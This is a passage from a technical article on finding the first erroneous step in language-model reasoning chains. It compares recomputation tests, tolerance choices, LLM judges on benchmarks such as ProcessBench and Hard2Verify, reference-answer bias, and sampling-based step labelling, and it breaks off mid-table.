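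In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues also carry errors forward, giving −1 to every step that depends on a mistake until the model corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. A model can therefore improve its share of correct steps by giving up early. Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks of the five models but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before making more errors.

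To test the rule, Fan and colleagues used step labels to choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. A judge first selected the attempts it rated as successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. The judge either carried errors forward or labelled each step independently. The human labels in the benchmark stayed the same throughout.

| Judge | Questions right with errors carried forward | Questions right with independent labels |
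|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Carrying errors forward helped two of the judges, probably because it distinguishes mistakes that ruin an attempt from those the model fixes. Suppose a model makes a mistake at step 3 of 10, never corrects it, and bases every later step on it. Only 2 steps count as correct when errors are carried forward, but 9 do when each step is labelled independently, the same number as if the model had corrected the mistake immediately.

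The rule also requires the judge to recognize which later steps depend on the mistake, and Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't do this reliably. But the evidence is thin, since their test may have used only 53 questions. All the percentages they report for it fit that number, and if it is right, the three changes amount to two, seven and three questions.

### Three meanings of "first error"

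Researchers also define the first error differently. Some mean the earliest false statement, some the earliest error that the answer depends on, and some the step after which success becomes unlikely. Each definition picks out S5 in run A, but they can pick out three different steps in other chains.

For example, suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 7. The correct answer is 142. The table shows an imaginary response, with made-up figures for how often the model would reach the correct answer if it continued many times from each point.

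| Step | What the model writes | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 is the third prime number. | 95% |
| 2 | I will list every multiple of 7 and count them. | 40% |
| 3 | 7, 14, 21 and so on up to 994 (the list leaves out 98). | 3% |
| 4 | There are 141 numbers in the list. | 1% |

The earliest false statement is in step 1, because 7 is the fourth prime, but the model never uses this claim. The earliest error that the answer depends on is in step 3, where the list leaves out 98. Step 2 contains no error, but it makes success unlikely because the model chooses a tedious method that it often gets wrong. Dividing 1,000 by 7 and rounding down would have been much safer.

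A grader who looks for the earliest false statement can ignore later steps, which makes labelling easier, but that statement may be harmless. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by telling their model annotators to count a false claim only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. The annotator must then read the whole chain and work out which steps the answer depends on.

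Wang, Singh and colleagues ask judges to rate each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. In one olympiad solution, a judge flagged the false claim that all but one of the roots of a certain polynomial have absolute value below 1. In the simplest case, the polynomial is (r − 1)(r + 2), whose roots, 1 and −2, both have absolute value of at least 1. The judge rated the mistake fatal because the rest of that part of the argument relied on it. But when Wang, Singh and colleagues score the judges, they treat minor, major and fatal defects alike, so the first step a judge flags may contain only a minor slip.

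Uesato and colleagues told their annotators that a major mistake is a step that contains incorrect information, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. In the example above, step 1 would count because it is false, but step 2 wouldn't because the model could still succeed by making a complete list.

The chance of success is most useful when it is hard to say whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the value of a tool-using model's action often has to be estimated from the final outcome. A web search may be sensible but find nothing. But the chance of success depends on which model continues from that point. A model that can list 142 numbers without a mistake might still have a 95 percent chance of success after step 2, so success would not become unlikely until step 3.

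## Finding the first wrong step by recomputing values

The chance of success after a step depends on which model continues from it, but whether 4 ÷ 2 equals 3 does not. If every step of a problem is a calculation, a program can redo the calculations in order and stop at the first one that comes out differently. Panda and colleagues do this with the responses to their arithmetic procedures:

1. For each variable, find the first value the model commits to. "S3 = 6.049 + 7.183 = 13.232" counts, and so does a table row or a sentence that gives the value. A line that only repeats the rule, such as "S3 = S1 + S2", does not.
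2. Apply the rule for that step to the values the model wrote earlier.
3. Accept the model's value if it is within 0.1 percent of the recomputed one, or within one unit of the last digit written.
4. Stop at the first wrong or missing value and record the correct prefix.
5. Classify the error.

The distinction in the first step matters because a response can list all the steps without carrying them all out. Among responses with the right number of numbered steps, 8.8 percent contained values for fewer than half of them, and only 36.9 percent had every step correct.

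To classify a wrong value, the program looks for another calculation that would produce it. It tries swapping the two operands, changing the operation and substituting other earlier values. If none of these produces the value, it records an arithmetic error. It records a missing value as a skipped step if later values appear, and as an early end to the response if they don't.

This can give the wrong cause. The 3 at S5 in run A was an arithmetic error, but S3 ÷ S2 is also 3, so the program would record the cause as a wrong operand. It would still correctly identify S5 as the first wrong step.

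### Two tests that agree on the first error

The comparison with the reference values and the local check can both be written as formulas. Let r be the reference values, m the model's values and S_t = S_a op S_b the rule for step t:

- Reference test: m_t = r_t
- Own-values test: m_t = m_a op m_b

In exact arithmetic, both tests find the same first wrong step. The proof is by induction. The model and the reference program start with the same two inputs, so m_1 = r_1 and m_2 = r_2. Suppose all the model's values before step t match the reference. Then m_a op m_b = r_a op r_b = r_t, so both tests compare m_t with the same number, and m_t passes both or fails both. If it passes, the model's values match the reference through step t, and the same argument applies to step t + 1. The tests therefore agree at every step up to and including the first failure.

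After that, m_a or m_b may differ from the reference, and the tests can give different results. Together, the tests distinguish four cases, all of which occur in runs A and B.

| Reference test | Own-values test | Likely meaning | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Correct step | S3 and S4 in both runs, S7 in run B |
| Fail | Fail | New mistake | S5 in both runs |
| Fail | Pass | Propagated error | S6 and S7 in run A |
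| Pass | Fail | New mistake that cancels an earlier one | S6 in run B |

*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests on chains of 64 additions. At each step, the model receives a new number, adds two of its earlier answers and keeps only the last four digits of the sum. The numbers are whole, so there is no rounding. The researchers limit how many recent answers the model can see, so it sometimes lacks a number it needs.

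In one run, 45 of the 64 answers were wrong. In 19 of these cases, the model did not have a number it needed. In the other 26, it correctly added numbers that were already wrong. The reference test alone would have reported 45 errors without showing that none of them was a miscalculation.

This experiment is also a good check on the method, because the researchers knew where the first error should occur. In a pilot run, the model could see only its last four answers, and it first went wrong at step 7, the first step that needed an older answer. In all 27 runs with restricted memory, the first wrong answer came at the first step that needed a number the model could not see.

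### What rounding does to the tests

Models often round their results, so a grader has to allow some tolerance. The tests can then disagree about where the first error is.

Suppose a model repeatedly multiplies by the same input, and each multiplication comes out 0.05 percent too high. Every step passes the own-values test at a tolerance of 0.1 percent. But the errors accumulate, and the twentieth value is just over 1 percent too high. A reference test with a tolerance of 1 percent would report the first error at step 20, although that multiplication was no worse than the others.

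Subtraction can magnify a rounding error much faster. Suppose S5 should be 100.04, the model writes 100.0, and the next step, S6, subtracts 100. The reference value for S6 is 0.04, but the model gets 0. The rounding was harmless at S5, but S6 fails the reference test by a wide margin. S6 still passes the own-values test, because 100.0 − 100 is 0.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing GPU software, points out that when terms nearly cancel, the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the result.

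But the own-values test can reject a correct value. If the model had written 100.0 but used the unrounded 100.04 in the next step, it would have correctly written 0.04, while the test would expect 0. A grader can reduce such false alarms by running both tests and reading the responses where the two tests disagree about the first error.

The rule about the last digit also prevents some false alarms. For example, 7.183 ÷ 6.049 is about 1.1875. A model that writes 1.19 is off by 0.2 percent but passes because the difference is less than 0.01. A model that writes 1.195 fails, though it would pass with a tolerance of 1 percent.

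The tolerance can change scores a great deal even when a grader checks only final answers. On the chemistry problems in *QCBench* (2025), relaxing the tolerance raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from about 17 to 43 percent.

### How far the models got

Panda and colleagues report their main step-level results for ten models that showed intermediate values in at least half of their responses. The average correct prefix fell from 88.8 percent on 5-step procedures to 28.4 percent on 95-step ones by the own-values test, and from 94.7 to 36.1 percent by the reference test.

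The reference test gives higher figures because its tolerance was 1 percent, while the test of the model's own values allowed only 0.1 percent. Accumulated rounding should otherwise make the reference test harder to pass. The appendix also gives each model's results at equal tolerances, over all lengths. The table shows the averages for the ten models.

| Correct prefix | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
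|---|---|---|
| Own-values test | 47% | 59% |
| Reference test | 44% | 57% |

At equal tolerances, the own-values test gives slightly higher figures, as expected. The published comparison is between 47 and 57 percent, so it mostly shows the effect of the tolerance. (The own-values test at 0.1 percent also has the last-digit rule, which makes it a little more lenient.)

The choice of written value matters less on average. Using the last value for each variable instead of the first changes the average reference result at 1 percent by less than a percentage point. But it raises Nemotron 3 Nano's result from 43 to 54 percent and lowers Qwen3-4B's from 52 to 48 percent. A model may correct a value later in its response, or replace a correct value with a wrong one. The program may also have extracted the wrong number.

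The average correct prefix fell from 88.8 to 28.4 percent, but it grew from 4.4 of 5 steps to 27 of 95. The fall therefore doesn't mean that models made their first mistake sooner in longer procedures. A constant error rate of 4 percent per step would give an average correct prefix of about 89 percent on 5 steps and 25 percent on 95. The published figures are close to this, so they are weak evidence that later steps are harder. They do show that an error somewhere becomes much more likely as the procedure gets longer.

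Longer look-backs also reduced the correct prefix. In the mixed procedures, it fell from 46.3 percent at a look-back of 1 to 37.2 percent at a look-back of 4, then stayed about the same up to a look-back of 7.

### Small inaccuracies and lost values

The tolerance affects some models far more than others. The next table gives the correct prefix by the own-values test for four of the ten models. The last two columns show the types of first error at the 0.1 percent tolerance, each as a share of all responses with visible values. State-tracking errors are wrong operands, swapped operands and skipped steps.

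| Model | Correct prefix, 0.1% tolerance | Correct prefix, 1% tolerance | First error is arithmetic | First error is state-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 51.7% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.9% | 67.4% | 34.7% | 25.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 42.3% | 43.0% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| Sarvam-30B | 42.2% | 42.7% | 19.4% | 38.8% |

Magistral Small seems to have followed the procedures well but calculated imprecisely. Its correct prefix rises by 33 points at the looser tolerance, which moves it from behind Qwen3-14B to well ahead. Nemotron 3 Nano gains less than a point, because a wrong operand usually gives a result that is off by much more than 1 percent. A ranking by correct prefix at a single tolerance would not distinguish imprecise calculation from wrong operands.

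Running the test at two tolerances is an easy way to separate small arithmetic errors from errors in choosing values. If most first errors disappear at a tolerance of 1 percent, a calculator would probably help the model. If they remain, the model may be using the wrong values, which a calculator wouldn't fix.

Arithmetic errors were the most common first errors overall, but the share of state-tracking errors rose from 22.5 percent on the shortest procedures to 36.3 percent on the longest. Wrong operands made up 14.8 percent of first errors at a look-back of 1 and between 22 and 26 percent at look-backs of 2 to 7, probably because a longer look-back gives the model more values to confuse.

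Some of the increase with length may come from how errors are classified. A longer procedure has more earlier values, so an arithmetic slip is more likely to match some other combination of them by chance, as the slip in run A did. The shares also depend on the tolerance, since accepting small inaccuracies would remove many arithmetic errors from the count and make state-tracking errors a larger share of the rest.

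### Right answers after a failed step

For seven of the ten models, 12 to 20 percent of responses reached the right answer despite containing a step that failed the own-values test. These responses were a large share of the correct ones. For Magistral Small, for example, they made up 18.4 percent of all responses and 39 percent of correct responses.

It would be a mistake to treat all of these as lucky guesses. There are several ways a response can end up in this group:

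- Two mistakes cancel, as in run B.
- The failed step has no effect on the answer, which can happen at look-backs above 1.
- The model corrects the value later, but the program uses the first one.
- The step is slightly inaccurate, and the difference disappears when the grader rounds the answer to three decimal places.

The last of these probably explains many of the cases for Magistral Small and Ministral 3 14B. They had the highest rates, 18.4 and 19.5 percent, and their correct prefixes rose the most at the looser tolerance. Repeating the count at 1 percent would show how many right answers followed a more serious error.

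Even when every step Sarvam-30B wrote was correct, its first tagged answer was right only 45 percent of the time. In the other cases, the model may have left out the answer or put it in the wrong format.

Stronger models made few errors for the method to find. On two of the easier datasets, which have results for all 15 models in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 had correct prefixes above 99 percent. In the 64-step additions of Mehrotra and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no errors in 576 steps each when they could see all the answers they needed. GPT-4.1 Mini got only 4 percent of the steps right. A benchmark for current models therefore needs steps that are harder or that demand more memory.

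### When the model chooses its own steps

An equation has no fixed list of reference values, so *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* computes them from the operations the model chose. The study trained copies of a small Qwen2.5 model to write operations such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Some copies also wrote the resulting equation after every operation, some after every few operations, and some never.

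An algebra program, SymPy, checks each of these equations in two ways:

- **Anchored:** start from the last equation the model wrote and apply the operations since then.
- **Cumulative:** start from the original equation and apply every operation so far, ignoring the equations in between.

These correspond to the own-values and reference tests, and they agree on the first wrong equation for the same reason. But neither penalizes an unusual route, so a model that begins by doubling both sides of the equation passes if it doubles them correctly.

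One of the problems is −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Subtracting 10 and dividing by −4 gives 2x + 13 = 33. Suppose a model writes 2x + 13 = 23 instead and then subtracts 13.

| Next equation | Anchored | Cumulative | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 10 | Correct | Wrong | Drift |
| 2x = 20 | Wrong | Correct | Recovery |

In the first case, the model carries its mistake forward. In the second, it returns to the correct path, even though 2x = 20 doesn't follow from the line above.

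Copies that wrote the equation after every operation tended to drift after a mistake. The less often a copy wrote the equation, the more likely it was to recover, but the less accurate it was. The copy that wrote every equation got 97 percent of final answers right. The one that wrote none got 59 percent, barely above the 56 percent for a copy trained to answer without any reasoning.

The study's explanation is that the models that recovered were not deriving each equation from the previous one. They were using patterns in the whole problem, so a wrong line had less influence on what came next. This fits another result. When the copy that wrote no equations got the right answer, its operations were wrong 16.6 percent of the time, while the copy that wrote every equation never reached a right answer through wrong operations. (Both figures are for runs in which the researchers did not interfere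 with the reasoning.)

A recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected its mistake. To establish that it did, a grader would have to look for an explicit correction in the text. The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model with specialized training, and larger models may recover for different reasons.

Another way to allow for different routes is to check that each step preserves the expression's value. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, do this for arithmetic and true-or-false expressions. After each step, they ask the model for the current expression. If the original was (3 + 5) × 2 and the model has added 3 and 5, it should give 8 × 2. A program evaluates both expressions and accepts the step if their values match, whichever part the model simplified first.

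A wrong expression can have the right value by coincidence. If the model had written 4 × 4, the expression would have passed the check because it also equals 16. The risk is much greater for true-or-false expressions, which have only two possible values. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues therefore also had Llama 3.3 70B judge each step and kept only the labels on which the two methods agreed. The extra question can also cause errors, because the model could carry out a step correctly and then miscopy the expression.

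### Where recomputation stops working

An automated checker may be unable to find a model's intermediate results in free text, even when the correct values are easy to obtain. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of 427 short programs. Running a program gives the exact value of every variable at every point, but the researchers still had to read the failed responses to find the first statement where the reasoning departed from the real execution. A model can, for example, describe a loop in one sentence without giving the value of any variable inside it.

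The program also needs the operation that the model should have used. In a fixed procedure, the prompt specifies it. In an open problem, the program can take the operation from the response, but then it can't detect a wrong choice of operation. For example, a model that compounds once a year instead of quarterly in the FinChain problem passes the own-values test at every step, because it applies the wrong formula correctly.

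Many steps in mathematics and science are not calculations. *VeryTrace* (2026) divides a response into computations, assumptions and deductions. It recomputes each computation from the values stated before it, and uses a language model to judge the assumptions and deductions. For a deduction, the judge receives the premises, the rule and the conclusion, and checks only whether the conclusion follows.

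## Finding the first wrong step with judges and with repeated sampling

When a program cannot recompute a step, a grader can have a judge read the chain and identify the first wrong step. The grader can also look for the error by repeated sampling, which means cutting the chain off after a certain step, having a model finish the solution several times from there, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A judge has to follow the argument, while sampling needs only an answer key and a model to write the continuations.

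### Scoring a judge

ProcessBench set the usual form of the test in 2024. The judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step in a solution, or −1 if there is none. Twelve open-weight models wrote the benchmark's 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH).

The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it passes. The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

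F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

The table shows how this works for three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Right step named in flawed solutions (a) | Correct solutions passed (b) | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "none" | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 100% | 75 | 66.7 |
| Balanced | 70% | 80% | 75 | 74.7 |

A judge that never finds an error scores 50% on the ordinary average but zero on F1. The balanced and lenient judges have the same average, but the balanced judge has a higher F1.

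Zheng and colleagues had each solution labeled by three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who also had the reference solution. If the three disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three agreed. This process eliminated about 30 percent of the solutions. The first three experts had agreed on only 48 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained. Because the benchmark leaves out solutions that experts can't agree on, it probably overstates how well a judge would do on solutions in general.

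In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Small specialized models have since closed much of that gap. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for a process reward model with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 for one with 14 billion. The Qwen3 model that Fan, Cong and colleagues trained on whole-solution verdicts reached 85.2.

The easier half of ProcessBench may be nearly saturated for the strongest models. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* includes an audit of Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 200 solutions from the GSM8K and MATH parts. It named the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and passed 97 of 100 correct ones, for an F1 of 90.6. In 2024, o1-mini had already averaged 86 percent on flawed solutions and 97 percent on correct ones across the same two parts, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the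 extra help of the reference solution and the answer in its prompt.

Models have probably become better at finding errors in school mathematics over these two years, even though the scores don't show it. Many of the remaining misses are probably disputes about the label, since the first three experts agreed on only 67 percent of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 59 percent of the flawed MATH ones. A sample of 100 flawed solutions is also too small to reveal a difference of a few points.

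### Judging harder proofs

Judges have much more trouble with proofs by strong models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a judge can't rely on checking a final answer. Even a true statement counts as an error if it lacks enough justification.

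Of the 29 judges tested, GPT-5 was the best at finding the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b came second with 60.6. Models that had done reasonably well on ProcessBench did far worse here.

| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

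The weak judges accepted nearly everything. The clearest example is Llama 3.3 70B, which passed about 98% of correct solutions but located the error in only about 1% of flawed ones. These two accuracies follow from their arithmetic mean of 49.4 and harmonic mean of 2.5.

The wording of the request also matters. Pandit and colleagues asked judges for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked "wrong" as the judge's answer. This raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that this request makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge is good enough to assess the steps.

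A judge also does better when it reasons longer within a single reading. At labelling steps right or wrong, gpt-oss-20b scored 59.7 with low reasoning effort and 70.9 with high. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings barely improved its score.

A judge may also be too weak for the solver it checks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 62 percent of the wrong steps in its own proofs but only 25 percent of those in proofs by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a benchmark keeps the same judge while the solvers improve, some of the apparent progress could come from mistakes the judge misses.

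Newer judges still make many errors on hard proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) first scores only the judge's verdict on a proof, then also requires its explanation and error location to match the experts'. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 got credit for rejecting 73 percent of invalid proofs under the first rule but only 55 percent under the second, because it sometimes rejected a proof with an explanation or error location that did not match the experts'. Its F1 fell from 76.0 to 64.9, just below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1, the best score under the second rule.

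One proposed remedy is to rewrite a proof as separate modules and check each on its own. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 mini. On Hard2Verify, the method found every error in about the same share of proofs as ordinary judging did, but it did better than ordinary judging by this measure on a set of research papers.

### Comparing with a reference solution

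Even with a reference solution, a judge can't find the first wrong step just by looking for the first place where the two solutions differ, because two people rarely solve a problem in the same steps. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives the example of a space station with 72 rooms in three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the question is how many kitchens the whole station has.

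| Reference solution | Student's solution | Corrected student's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 72 ÷ 3 = 24 rooms per cylinder | 1. Each cylinder has 19 + x rooms | Same |
| 24 − 12 − 7 = 5 kitchens per cylinder | 2. The station has 57 + 3x rooms | Same |
| 3 × 5 = 15 kitchens | 3. 57 + 3x = 72 | Same |
| | 4. 3x = 15 | Same |
| | 5. x = 5 | Same |
| | 6. The station has 5 kitchens | 6. The station has 3x = 15 kitchens |

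The student's first five steps are correct, but none matches the reference step beside it. The corrected version keeps the student's method and changes only what is wrong, so the first place it differs from the student's solution is the first error.

Srivatsa and colleagues had each judge write such a correction from the reference solution before looking for the error. The table shows the share of first errors that the judges located exactly in 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, all of which contained an error. Choosing a step at random would have found 9.5 percent of the first errors.

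| Judge | Problem and student's solution only | With the reference solution | With the corrected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

These models are now old, and current ones would do better. The more lasting result comes from a classifier that Srivatsa and colleagues trained to predict whether a judge would find an error. The most informative feature was how closely the comparison solution matched the student's work up to the error, and the least informative was whether the judge could solve the problem itself.

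Qwen2.5-72B-Math did badly because it often failed to correct the mistake. In one problem, James will be 35 in five years, and Matt will then be twice his age. The student had the relation backwards and wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, where x is Matt's current age. The model's attempted correction kept the same wrong relation in the form x + 5 = 35/2, then made several false deductions until it arrived at the reference answer, 65. The correction first differed in substance from the student's solution after the error, so comparing the two pointed to the wrong step. The model could solve the same problem correctly when it started from scratch.

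### What the final answer gives away

Giving a judge the answer can also make it look better at checking reasoning than it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of these, 107 contained a false step, including 24 that still reached the right answer. Eight judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step.

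The judges located the first wrong step exactly in an average of 26 percent of the flawed solutions without the reference answer and 38 percent with it. With the answer, the share of flawed solutions in which they named no step fell from 38 to 17 percent, but the share in which they named a step that came too late rose from 21 to 35 percent. One would expect more late flags if the judges worked backwards from the wrong conclusion.

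Seeing the correct answer made the judges 30 percentage points more likely to flag a solution whose own answer was wrong, but no more likely to flag one that had reached the right answer through a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false reference answers and left the solutions unchanged:

- For flawed solutions, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact step without any reference answer. With the false one, the judges passed 98 of these solutions. With the true one, they passed two.
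- For sound solutions, they supplied a wrong answer that conflicted with the conclusion. Flags rose by 58 points, and 83 percent of the new ones blamed a step before the conclusion.

Such false answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the physics questions closely and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective. A benchmark that gives its judge the answer key should therefore also run the judge without it. The audit of Claude Opus 5.5 did not do this, so its 85 percent does not show how well the model finds errors without the key.

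The judges' low scores are partly due to unreliable labels. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent on the exact step. Yeadon and colleagues also scored the judges on 19 solutions where the physicists, a separate set of AI labels and the final label all named the same step. The judges found 38 percent of those errors without the answer and 63 percent with it. These errors are probably also clearer and easier to find, so it is hard to tell how much the disputed labels affect the scores.

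Accepting a neighbouring step is a common way to allow for this ambiguity, but it also makes guessing easier. In the physics study, it raised the success rate of judges working without the answer by 11 points, but it would have raised the rate for randomly placed flags by 14. The same caution applies to the 94 percent in the Claude Opus 5.5 audit, where nine of the judge's 15 misses were one step off. In a six-step solution, a random wrong choice is next to the labelled step a third of the time, so about five of the 15 misses would be one step off by chance.

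Judges tend to locate the first error more accurately when they can see later steps. When the physics judges saw one step at a time, with the rest hidden, the rate at which they identified the exact step fell from 26 to 20 percent, although this setup also changed the task in other ways. Zhang and colleagues report a larger effect for reward models, which placed 37.6 percent of first errors at the wrong step without seeing later steps and 15.7 percent when they could see them. The researchers attribute this difference mostly to detours that look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

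A judge that reads a whole chain at once may accept a step because it follows from an earlier false one. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing each claim only against claims already accepted. The method runs through the chain many times. If a claim has an 80 percent chance of following from its premises, the method keeps it as a premise in about 80 percent of the runs, and each later claim's score is an average over all the runs. This worked very well on long synthetic chains, but an ordinary judge did at least as well on PRMBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with planted errors.

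### Sampling continuations

Repeated sampling began as a way to label training data without paying human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to label steps for training a process reward model. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut each solution off after the step and had a seven-billion-parameter model write eight continuations.

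They give two ways to turn the results into a label. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach it. If two of the eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

Checking every step this way takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. OmegaPRM samples continuations from the middle of a solution that ended in a wrong answer. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. The table shows the search on a 16-step solution whose first error is at step 11.

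| Cut after step | Do any of 8 continuations succeed? | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | No | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | No | 11 |

Four checks with eight samples each require 32 continuations in total, while checking all 16 steps would require 128. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the steps adds only one check. Luo and colleagues used the method to produce more than 1.5 million step labels.

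### When the samples mislead

Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives. This means at least one continuation of a sound beginning must succeed and every continuation of a flawed one must fail, but neither is guaranteed.

On a hard problem, a model may rarely reach the correct answer even when its steps so far are sound. If each continuation succeeds 10 percent of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. In the example above, the search has to recognize that the solution is sound through step 8 and again through step 10. At that success rate, both checks are correct only 32 percent of the time.

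A false failure at step 8 is especially harmful because the binary search then skips the second half. Checking every step offers some protection. If a continuation from step 10 succeeds, the first eight steps must also have been capable of leading to the right answer, since steps 9 and 10 are one way of continuing them. A grader that checks every step could use this to overrule the failure at step 8.

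Sampling more continuations makes a false failure less likely, but getting the chance below 5 percent in this case takes 29 continuations. Four such checks need 116 continuations, nearly as many as the 128 needed to check all 16 steps with eight continuations each.

False successes have the opposite effect. A continuation can correct an earlier mistake, make a second one that cancels it, or guess the answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, 231 of the 2,017 solutions with a wrong step (11 percent) still ended in the right answer. If every continuation from a flawed beginning had an 11 percent chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 62 percent of the time, and the beginning would get a hard label of correct. The real figure would be lower because some errors almost always lead to a wrong answer, but a single success is still weak evidence that a step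 is correct.

This problem is worse on harder questions. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, 18.8 percent for MATH and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH. Requiring more successes before calling a step sound would catch more of these wrong steps, but it would also mark more sound steps as wrong when the solution is hard to finish from them.

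### Where success becomes unlikely

Even with unlimited samples, repeated sampling would find only the point where success becomes unlikely, which is one of the three meanings of "first error". In the earlier example of counting the multiples of 7, the chance of success was 95 percent after the first step, 40 percent after the second and 3 percent after the third.

Sampling would not reveal the harmless false statement at step 1. With eight samples, the hard label would nearly always pass step 2 and would fail step 3 in 78 percent of cases. A grader who required at least half the continuations to succeed would usually mark step 2 wrong, although it only introduces a tedious method and contains nothing false.

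Using a stronger model to write the continuations reduces false failures, but such a model can also repair more mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) says sampled labels are highly sensitive to the choice of model and often very noisy. It identifies reflection as a cause of inflated estimates, because a model that reconsiders its work can recover from a wrong step and make that step look correct. The paper's method corrects for this and revises the labels over several rounds.

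Noisy labels can still be useful for choosing between solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. With DeepSeek-67B as the solver, its choices were right 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers. To pick well, a reward model only needs to score good solutions higher than bad ones, which it can do without locating the errors in the bad ones.

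On ProcessBench, a Math-Shepherd reward model scored 31.5. On the Omni-MATH part, it located 14 percent of first errors and wrongly reported an error in 27 percent of the correct solutions. A model of similar size that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. Some of that difference comes from the second model's newer base model, which was trained on mathematics.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several kinds of training in the same setup, which gives better evidence about the labels themselves. The model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low at locating errors, well below the models trained on real step annotations.

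## Where in the chain first errors fall

A researcher who has located the first wrong step in many responses can ask whether a model tends to go wrong near the beginning of a chain or near the end. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same everywhere. If each step is right with probability p, whatever came before, the chance of getting n steps right is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this equal to a success rate s and solve for the length:

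n = ln s ÷ ln p

The table gives the results, rounded to whole steps.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
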